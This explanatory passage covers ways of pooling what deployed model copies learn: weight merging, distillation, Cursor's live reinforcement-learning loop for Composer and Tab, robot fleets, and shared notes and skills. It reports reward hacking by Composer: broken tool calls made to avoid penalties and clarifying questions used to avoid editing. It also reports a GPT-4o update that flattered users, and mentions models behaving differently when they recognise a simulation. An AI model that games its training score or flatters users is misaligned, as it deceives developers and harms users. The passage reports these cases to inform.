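No single multiplier suits everything the models have learned. Suppose all 1,000 fine-tuned models raised one weight by 0.1, and only the shipping company's model raised a second weight by 0.1. Averaging the changes raises the first weight by 0.1 but the second by only 0.0001. Adding them raises the second weight by 0.1 but the first by 100. Averaging therefore almost erases what only one copy learned, while adding exaggerates what the copies learned in common.

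The changes can also have opposite signs and cancel. TIES merging, a method from 2023 whose name comes from "trim, elect sign", deals with both problems. It first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining positive and negative changes separately and chooses the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. In this made-up example with three models, each keeps its two largest changes.

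| Weight | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.13 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.07 | −0.6 |

For weight B, TIES keeps Model 1's change at full strength because that weight barely changed in the other two models. For weight C, it keeps Model 3's change and discards Model 2's. If something Model 2 learned depended on that change, the merged model may no longer be able to do it.

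Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured how well merging works as models train separately for longer. They fine-tuned models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights in five areas, for up to five times the training length that was best for each model on its own. Plain averaging worked best for models trained only briefly, and had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy by the end of the range. TIES worked best for models trained for 1.5 to 5 times that length. To check whether the models had drifted into different valleys, they measured how far the loss rises on the straight line between two models. This barrier grew steadily with training but stayed moderate. They suggest that their fine-tuning method kept the models in the valley they started in by restricting how the weights could change.

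TIES seems useful only when copies have diverged a lot. Horoi and colleagues used it inside DiLoCo on copies that had separated just 30 steps earlier. It did no better than averaging, and trimming more of the changes made the results worse.

### More models and bigger models

The largest set of measurements comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming, and tested 10,866 mergers of them. The average loss across all nine areas followed a simple formula:

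loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of models merged, b is a small correction, and both the floor and A depend on model size. Merging five models gave 85% of the improvement from merging all nine, and merging six gave 90%. With eight or more models, the choice of merging method made little difference. Wang and colleagues report that merging took negligible computing and performed almost as well as fine-tuning one model on all the data together.

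The formula has this shape because the change in each model has a part typical of the whole group and a part of its own. Averaging k models keeps the typical part and shrinks the individual parts, whose contribution to the loss falls roughly as 1/k. The floor is the loss of a model that has made only the typical change. For pooling, this result is mixed because the individual parts contain both noise and whatever only one copy learned.

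Nine merged models had an average loss of 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 at 32 billion. Most of that improvement could be because larger models predict text better even without merging. A better test compares the merged model with the models that went into it, as *FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did for five specialists. Summing their task vectors kept an average of 91% of the specialists' scores at 4 billion weights and 96% at 8 billion.

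Those averages hide a near-total failure in tool use, which means writing correct commands for outside software. The one specialist of the five that had learned this skill scored 66.0% on a test of it at the smaller model size. The merged model scored 31.1%, while specialists in other subjects, which had no training in tool use, scored just under 30%. Doubling the size of the model didn't help, and the best of the merging methods that need no further training reached only 39.1%, against 67.5% for the specialist. Neither conflicts of sign nor the size or similarity of the changes consistently explained the failure.

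Results also depend on the original model and on whether the specialists are merged all at once or one at a time. When Cai and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the best merger kept only 57% of the specialists' scores. With two of the methods, merging the five specialists one at a time, as a developer might if each arrived in a different month, gave scores about 12% lower than merging them all at once. Some of this loss may be avoidable. In *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), researchers adapted the specialists before merging them, and the best merged models scored 3% to 5% higher on average than the specialists.

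### Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation does not change the weights of the original models. A teacher model that already has some ability produces answers, and a student model trains to imitate them. Because only outputs pass between the two, they can have different sizes and ancestors. Distillation would work with the +1 and −1 models from the one-weight example, since they behave identically.

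In the simplest version, the teacher writes a collection of answers and the student learns to predict them word by word. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the weakness of this method: the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. A good teacher rarely makes an arithmetic mistake in the second line of a calculation, so the student sees few examples of what to do after one, and its training has hardly prepared it for when it makes such a mistake itself.

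Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 therefore corrects the student on its own attempts, a method called on-policy distillation. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a process in which the student first writes a complete answer. At every position in that answer, the teacher then calculates how likely each possible next word is, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

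Suppose the student has written "Three months' rent at $1,000 a month comes to", and gives "$2,000" a probability of 70% and "$3,000" a probability of 30%. The teacher gives them 10% and 90%. A common measure of the mismatch multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the teacher's, and adds the results:

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 1.03

If training brings the student to 50% for each answer, the mismatch falls to about 0.51, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. The student gets a correction like this for every word it writes, instead of one score for the whole answer. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) extends the method to an earlier stage of training, in which the student continues passages of ordinary text and a teacher corrects the continuations.

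*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains a weakness of this measure. Because the measure weights every word by the student's own probability, it severely penalizes the student for doing things the teacher wouldn't do, but puts little direct pressure on the student to learn things it never tries. For example, a teacher that has learned an unusual way to settle shipping disputes will correct a student's clumsy attempts at the method. But if the student never attempts it, the teacher has nothing to correct, so someone has to give the student examples first.

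Distillation doesn't always need a second model. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training. The student gets only a problem, while the teacher also gets its solution. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the extra information can also be a demonstration or the record of a failed test. The method works when a model is better at judging an attempt with the answer in front of it than at producing one unaided. It is useful for pooling because it can turn information from one instance's context into a change in the weights that every instance shares.

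Cai and colleagues compared merging with a form of on-policy distillation in which each of the five specialists corrected one student in its own subject. At the smaller model size, the student matched the tool-use specialist's score. Its worst result on any test was 71% of the corresponding specialist's score at the smaller size and 86% at the larger, compared with 47% at both sizes for the sum of task vectors. The two methods did about equally well on average, but distillation took about ten hours at the smaller size, while adding the task vectors took 37 seconds. The student also had a head start, because it had already trained on data from all five subjects and was good at tool use before distillation began.

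### Collecting records instead of weights

The experiments with averaging and merging favor combining copies often. Copies combined every 30 steps lose a little performance, and specialists merged only after they finish training can lose a whole skill. Instances of a deployed model avoid these losses because their weights don't change while they work. They diverge only in what they have seen, which their developer can collect as text.

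Training one model on the collected records makes merging unnecessary. Records of a shipping dispute and a hospital contract can go into the same batch, so each step uses both and training can optimize the weights for both. When developers train models separately and combine them later, they compute each set of weight changes without regard to the other. Records are also more versatile than weight changes. McMahan and colleagues note that an update never contains more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less. A developer with the records can recalculate the update and can also use them to train a later model, whereas a task vector fits only the model it came from.

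Training one model on all the copies' data doesn't always work better than merging the copies. At the smaller model size in Cai and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a mixture of 70% of each subject's data kept an average of only 74% of the specialists' scores, compared with 91% for the sum of task vectors. It kept nearly all of the tool-use performance, and its weakest result was better than the weakest result of any merged model without further training. But it did much worse in mathematics and science. Pooling the copies' data helps only if the developer also finds a good way to train on it.

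Sometimes the developer can't collect the records, because clients won't release them or there is too much data to move. Averaging the changes is then the natural substitute, although it protects secrets less well than it may seem. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a simple model represents a text by which words it contains, so the update from one user's phone reveals exactly which words that person has typed. They expect updates from more complex networks to be harder, but not impossible, to read.

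## Retraining a model on the work its copies have done

A developer who has saved the records of a million conversations still has to decide what the model should learn from them. A transcript shows what an instance did, but often not whether it should do the same thing next time. The easiest evidence to collect on that is whether users keep or delete the model's work and whether they complain. To retrain on this evidence, the developer records the work, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it to everyone. The new checkpoint's work then supplies the records for the next round.

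The programming tool Cursor has one of the best-documented loops of this kind. Its model Composer reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), describe how Cursor can release an improved Composer as often as every five hours. In November 2026, after this research appeared, Cursor became Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

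Most of a coding model's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated environments. A simulation can imitate a computer closely, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate, and training on real use removes the need to do so. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes recognize a simulation and behave differently in it.

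### What the records leave out

In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint of Composer. Cursor's software logs what users do with Composer's work and sends the log for training.

The log holds only what the software can detect. A programmer may delete a good edit because her manager has canceled the feature, or keep a bad one because she hasn't read it, and the log records what she did but not why. Users who give up on the tool stop producing records, so the remaining records come mostly from people it already suits. The company also gets no records from customers who haven't agreed to let it train on their work. Cassano pointed out that the loop can't start from a poor model, because people won't use one and so won't give it any feedback.

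Real use also provides only one attempt at each task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer, said that a model in a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the other two probably contain a mistake. If only two succeed, the task is hard and those two are worth imitating. When a programmer asks once and dislikes the result, it is unclear from the record whether Composer made an avoidable mistake or the task was hard.

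### Turning reactions into a score

Cursor first used this kind of loop on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion it displays gets a clear yes or no. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected score of

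0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show only suggestions with a better chance than that.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the measured gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. A programmer's choice to accept or reject a suggestion can still be misleading, because they may reject a correct suggestion that arrives too late or accept a faulty one and discover the fault later.

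Composer's work is harder to score, because a user can react to a long session in many ways. Any formula for combining those reactions has gaps, and the model tends to learn to exploit them during training. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the developer meant it to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

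The first involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally threw out any record that contained a broken call. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. To see why, suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. A real attempt has an expected score of −0.6. An attempt with a broken call is dropped from the data, which is equivalent to scoring zero, so training favors the broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping those records and counting the broken calls as bad behavior.

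In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's score came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but under this scoring asking never became worse than editing, and Composer edited code less and less often. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring Composer and changed the scoring to stop it.

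In both hacks, as with Tab, the model holds back because a score of zero is better than a likely penalty. Cursor intended Tab to learn this, but not Composer.

### Why the records have to be fresh

Once each action has a score, the training program can calculate how to change the weights. Tab's method, called a policy gradient, applies this rule to every recorded action and averages the results:

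change in weights = step size × score × slope of the logarithm of the action's probability

The logarithm matters because its slope is steeper for rare actions. If a model seldom tries something, each successful attempt changes the weights more, which makes up for the small number of attempts.

This compensation works only if the records come from the checkpoint that the developer is updating. In a made-up example, a model can fix a bug by patching one line, which scores 0.1 on average, or by rewriting the function, which scores 0.3 on average. With two options, each record pushes the model toward the option recorded, by the score times the current probability of the other option.

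| Records | Current model | Total push toward patching | Total push toward rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 patches, 10 rewrites | Patches 90% of the time | 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |
| The same 100 records | Patches 50% of the time | 90 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 50 patches, 50 rewrites | Patches 50% of the time | 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 |

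At first the model correctly learns to rewrite more often. If the developer then trains the changed model on the old records again, it shifts back toward the worse fix. Training it on new records of its own work moves it toward rewriting again.

Developers can reweight old records to correct the mismatch, but the correction becomes less reliable as the checkpoints diverge. Cursor instead collects new data for each update, which requires a fast cycle. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The loop works best in short rounds, as do the averaging methods that combine copies every few steps.

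Keeping the training data fresh leaves hardware idle. In simulated training, some machines can keep making new attempts while others update the weights, if the developer accepts slightly outdated records. In the live loop, Cassano said, processors sit idle for long periods. Users' reactions are also so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of them.

### Testing and releasing the checkpoint

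A new checkpoint may be worse than the last one in ways that don't show up in the scores. Cursor therefore runs a set of tests on it, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it only if they show no significant decline. The tests cover only some abilities, and they could miss a slow decline even in those. If each update weakened a skill by 0.1%, no single round of testing would be likely to detect the change, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks of five-hour cycles, the skill would be almost 10% weaker.

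Pooled records can also spoil a test if they include its contents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a larger model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the CursorBench test.

Cursor ran A/B tests to check whether the loop was helping users, giving some the new version and others the old one. Jackson and colleagues report three results for Composer 1.5.

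| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Delay in responding | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. If 80 of every 100 edits stayed before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. Detecting such a difference reliably takes several thousand edits from each version. A popular tool can easily collect that many, but a small one may not be able to. Jackson and colleagues don't say how large the tests were or how many updates produced the gains, so the results don't show how much a single five-hour cycle improves the model.

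Distributing the new weights is quick compared with the rest of the process. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but Dzhulgakov said that one training step changes only some of the weights, so the file of changes can be around 20 times smaller. During training, Fireworks usually sent this file to data centers on other continents in under a minute, and each center paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load it. Cursor uses the same technology in the live loop. By comparison, the 1,000 emulated lawyers needed half a working year just to tell one another about their clients.

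### An update that flattered its users

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will notice that something is wrong. This argument is good for broken commands but weaker for faults that users may like, such as a model repeatedly telling them they are right.

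OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

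The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether people liked the answers. A measure that didn't depend on users' approval might have caught the problem, but more feedback of the same kind would not have.

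By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old checkpoint, but restoring it also removed whatever the update had improved.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records what someone thought of an answer soon after reading it. If that person quits a job because the model encouraged it and regrets it six months later, the training data won't include that regret. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results look good.

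### How often developers retrain on use

Cursor's five-hour cycle is unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other companies trained on fixed datasets or the judgments of paid workers, and released new weights only in named versions every few months. OpenAI roughly fits that description, having reported five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model joined ChatGPT in May 2024.

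Anthropic also trains its Claude models on some data from their use. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists, among other sources, data from users who send feedback or otherwise allow it. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. But by default it doesn't train on what commercial customers send to its coding tool, so much of the work its models do is never used to train them.

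Cursor also uses its records in the slower way. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, such as developers' exchanges with coding agents. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 followed as separate releases. Cursor's product page for *Composer* still listed the live loop in December 2026.

The fast and slow methods can use different records. A policy gradient needs recent actions by the model in training, but a model can learn to predict text from any record, including one a different model produced two years ago. A new model can therefore still learn from an old log of a programmer correcting an agent. It can learn how programmers work and what mistakes agents make, even though the log is no longer good evidence about how to adjust the new model's own behavior.

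OpenAI and Anthropic use data from deployment as one of several inputs to a new version of their general-purpose models. They have good reasons not to copy Cursor's schedule. OpenAI's checks before a release include long sessions with expert testers, safety tests and an A/B test, which would be hard to fit into five hours. A coding tool can also record whether an edit stays in the code, but there is no comparable evidence on whether a chatbot's marriage advice worked. Even at Cursor, the live training, which Dzhulgakov called "the cherry on top", comes after Composer has learned to reason and use tools in simulation.

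### Robots that learn from one another's attempts

Robots provide a clearer test of pooling because it is usually obvious whether a robot has completed a task such as packing a box. The models that control them turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop at the company Physical Intelligence. Robots attempt a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and experts sometimes take over to correct a mistake.

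A second network learns from these attempts to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. Any action that brings the robot closer to finishing than the network predicted gets the label "good". The main model then trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the model is deployed again, the developers set the label to "good", so it can use what it learned from failures without imitating them.

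This training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. But on assembling boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice their starting level after the second. Amin and colleagues started each round from the original pretrained checkpoint and trained it on all the data collected for the task so far, because this kept the model from drifting over several rounds.

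Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran a much faster loop. Sixteen robots sharing one model worked on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. They uploaded each attempt as they finished it and received new weights every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a model trained only on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on older recordings had already raised the score to 0.88. The live stage added the remaining 0.07 on average, and 0.12 on the longest tasks. During that stage, the team froze the part of the network that interprets images and language and trained only the part that produces movements, which helped preserve what the model had already learned.

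The largest fleet in these studies, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), had 96 robots. They learned to put a phone and its accessories into a box and close it, which takes two to three minutes. Operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but didn't demonstrate anything new. When a robot failed, the training program took up to three seconds of video from just before the end of the attempt and searched other robots' successes for similar moments. It then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments.

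The researchers tested the results on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 attempts for each version of the model.

| Training | Success at packing the phone |
|---|---|
| Before the fleet's own experience | 79.2% |
| 16 robots, without the search for similar moments | 64.2% |
| 16 robots, with the search | 86.7% |
| 96 robots, with the search | 98.3% |

The two test robots gained the skill from other robots' packing, whereas the hospital lawyer can't gain skill from the shipping lawyer's work. But simply pooling successes made the model worse than it was at the start. Training on data from eight robots also made it worse, even with the search, perhaps because they had collected too few successes to match the variety of failures. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so a bigger fleet also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether data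 from 96 robots improves the model more than data from 16 robots working six times as long.

Sending out new weights more often didn't always help either. With 16 robots, 86.7% of attempts succeeded when the robots received new weights every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% at every 100 steps and 80.0% at every 1,500. Each figure comes from 120 attempts, so the difference between 86.7% and 80.0% could easily be chance, but the drop at 100 steps is less likely to be. The robots may have had too little time to gather experience with each version.

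### Late verdicts and local lessons

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most sessions are short. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. An eight-hour task can't contribute a result to a five-hour cycle, and Cassano expects Cursor, which is now trying to shorten the cycle, to lengthen it again later. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* already describes simulated training weighted toward problems that take many hours. A contract can take far longer to judge, because a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until a dispute three years later. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model's checkpoint many times.

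A single score for a long task also gives little information about which steps helped or hurt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final score, so training on that score does little to correct it. Cursor's remedy is distillation from the same model with a hint in its context, such as a list of the available tools. The training program adds the hint at the bad call, and the correction applies only to that point in the record.

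The remedy works only if a person or program can find the mistake afterward. A call to a missing tool can be found from the error message it produces. But if a negotiation fails because the other side took offense at something in the second meeting, nobody may ever know where to put the hint.

Other lessons are true for only one client. Suppose programmers at one company accept a certain kind of suggestion 90% of the time, and programmers at another accept it 10% of the time. Under Tab's simplified scoring, showing it earns an average of 0.65 at the first company and −0.15 at the second. If the two companies use the tool equally, the overall average is 0.25. Unless something in the context distinguishes the companies, a shared model then learns to show the suggestion at both, even though the second company's programmers reject it 90% of the time. If the first company accounts for only 5%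 of use, the average falls to −0.11, and the model learns to hide the suggestion even from the first company, where programmers usually accept it.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. The updates need large batches, but each version would have far fewer reactions to learn from. Cursor would also have several sets of weights that diverge as they train. If it later wanted one model with all their lessons, it would have to merge the weights or train again on the combined records.

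## Sharing written notes and skills instead of retraining

If a company's programmers keep rejecting a certain kind of suggestion, a developer can note this in a file and put the file into the context of every instance that works for the company, instead of retraining the model. An instance can also write down what it learned from a job, so that others can read it before they start similar jobs. This also pools experience, but the lessons are stored as text and the model's weights don't change.

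### Writing, finding and correcting a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs this cycle without human help. It works with agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. When an agent finishes a task, a language model reads the record and judges whether the agent succeeded. The agent's model then writes several short lessons about methods to repeat or, if the agent failed, mistakes to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. When the next task arrives, the system searches its store for experiences similar in meaning to the new task and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

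Suppose an instance drafts a shipping contract that contradicts the client's standard terms, which are in a separate annex. The lesson might be "Read the annexes before drafting", and the search should find it the next time an instance drafts a contract for that client.

On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, these lessons raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping attempts, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results.

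ReasoningBank adds new lessons to the old ones without removing any, so bad lessons remain. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a playbook of separate entries, each with counters for how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful while working. A model proposes additions and corrections, and ordinary software inserts them and removes near-duplicates, leaving the other entries unchanged. This avoids the risk that a model will discard useful notes when it rewrites the whole file. In one run with an earlier method, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without any notes.

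The playbook raised the average score of a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent from 42.4% to 59.4% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for things like email and files. The model that wrote the playbook could see the correct answers. When it had only natural feedback, such as whether code ran, the score was still 57.2%. But on a test of labeling financial terms, where there was no such feedback, notes that the model wrote as it worked lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. A model that can't tell whether its work was right may write down a mistake as advice, so notes, like retraining, depend on timely feedback.

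### One store for many agents

In these two experiments, the notes came from one model at a time. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) gave 34 agents running different language models a common store of five-step excerpts from successful attempts, instead of written lessons. An agent could search the store at any point in a task to see what another agent had done next in a similar situation.

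On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the store raised the average success rate from 47.1% to 55.1%. Similar situations don't always require the same action, so the researchers also trained a small program to predict which excerpts would help. Success reached 64.3% when that program chose the excerpts. The gain on WebArena was much smaller, from 18.2% to 20.5%, or about two more of the 88 test tasks. Agents benefited from the records of weaker models as well as stronger ones. The store had no defense against an agent that contributed harmful records.

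In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight users whose agents shared a library of skills for six days. A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task. Each night, another agent compared the day's successful and failed uses of each skill, then revised the skill, left it unchanged or wrote a new one. The system tested each proposed change against the current version and released only the changes that did better.

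By the sixth day, the agents' score had risen from about 23% to 35% on search tasks and from 12% to 22% on creative ones. Most proposals failed the nightly test, and on social tasks such as summarizing messages, only one rewritten skill reached the users. That skill was named after a task in the benchmark, so part of the gain may have come from agents getting the same tasks again.

In a smaller test from the same study, success at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once the written skill described where and how to save it. Success at working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the task's greater dependence on nuanced reasoning.

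A thousand instances would produce lessons much faster than eight users do, and somebody would have to combine them. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on financial calculations was 87.0% when a model added lessons one attempt at a time, but 72.5% when it combined the lessons from 100 attempts at once. The number of playbook entries fell from 264 to 21. The model kept generic reminders and dropped specifics such as exact rounding rules, even though all the lessons fitted in its context. Averaging the weight changes of many copies loses rare lessons in much the same way.

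Li and colleagues reduce the loss by combining the lessons in stages. They would split 100 lessons into about ten groups, combine the lessons within each group, and then combine the results. They also enter every lesson twice, in shuffled order, so that it has two chances of being kept. On AppWorld, with 40 attempts at a time, this method scored 65.8%, compared with 55.7% for combining everything at once and 53.3% for no notes. It took seven minutes, compared with 86 minutes for learning from one attempt at a time.

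Some lessons shouldn't go to every instance. *MemCo* (2026) points out that the value of a shared experience depends on where the receiving agent works. The system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) puts general lessons in a shared pool but keeps each user's preferences in a separate memory. With a system like this, every legal instance could learn to check the annexes, while only those working for the shipping company would learn how much its finance director will concede.

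### Skills as files

Several current products can use skills stored as ordinary files. In Anthropic's format, a skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, which begins with the skill's name and a one-line description. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and examples. An agent uses the descriptions to find a skill that suits its task.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tested such folders with coding tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curated skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, but skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills. Self-written skills did help in *SkillAxe* (2026), where an Excel assistant running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 69 skills based on a set of training tasks and its success rate rose from 16% to 52%. A library of 22 more carefully refined skills did equally well.

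A skill only helps if the agent opens it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit shrinks when agents have to pick skills from a large, noisy collection, because they often can't tell which are worth loading. Searching for skills and then adapting them to the task still raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a set of command-line tasks from 57.7% to 65.5%. *SkillRet* (2026) found that standard search models struggle with large skill libraries, but that training them to find skills helps.

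### Notes compared with changes to the weights

Sharing notes is faster than retraining. An instance can use a written lesson in the next conversation, while even Cursor's retraining loop takes about five hours. Notes are also cheap to produce. Li and colleagues spent $1.67 on their AppWorld playbook.

But instances have to read notes again in every conversation, whereas a lesson in the weights takes up no context. That playbook has about 6,900 tokens, so instances would read nearly seven billion tokens over a million conversations. Developers can reduce the cost by storing and reusing the calculations for text that doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues found that this cut the cost of input by 82.6% in one test.

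People can also inspect notes and remove them one at a time. OpenAI had to restore an entire earlier checkpoint to stop GPT-4o's flattery, but someone could find and delete a bad entry in a playbook. Zhang and colleagues suggest deleting entries when an expert spots an error or when privacy law requires a company to erase something.

A store can grow almost without limit, but an instance can use only what fits in its context. Farhat and Desmond (2026) note in *Decoupling Memory from Context* that continually adding to a shared context raises costs and eventually makes the model perform worse. Their system retrieves only the part relevant to each question, so the amount an instance reads stays constant as the store grows, but the instance then depends on the search to find the right part.

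*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of learning. A model with 9 billion weights worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including one where it fixed bugs in a single codebase. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before letting it learn from them, so any gain came from earlier tasks.

| What the model kept from earlier tasks | Average success |
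|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changes to its weights, from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts, replayed in its context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Context alone provided about 90% of the gain from using both. But three of the environments had only 21 or 22 tasks, which is very little experience for training weights. In the fourth, which had 44, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as context alone. Cursor trains on billions of tokens in each cycle, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from a few dozen tasks than from a million conversations.

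The model also learned different things from the two methods. With past attempts in its context, it wasted less time exploring, but it increasingly submitted database code without testing it first. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the testing.

Written notes may hold less than the whole attempts that Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the possible improvement from experience agents achieved in six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and poker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, achieving 25.4% with its full history in context but only 18.2% with a notepad. GPT-5.4 achieved 20.1% with its full history, 7.8% with a notepad and 8.6% with a playbook like Zhang and colleagues'. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did slightly better with notes. Agents also kept relying on outdated beliefs, for example after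 the researchers reorganized a database halfway through the test. Keeping the full history works for one agent with a few dozen tasks, but no instance could read the complete records of 1,000 lawyers before starting work.

Notes are probably weakest at passing on skill that is hard to put into words. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) comes close to testing this. A small model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains only a faint clue, so the model had to learn a pattern from many reports. One method of improving its written instructions produced generic advice about financial analysis, and predictions for later years got worse. A form of distillation that changed the weights raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to about 62%. But reinforcement learning, which also changes the weights,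 did badly because the feedback was too noisy.

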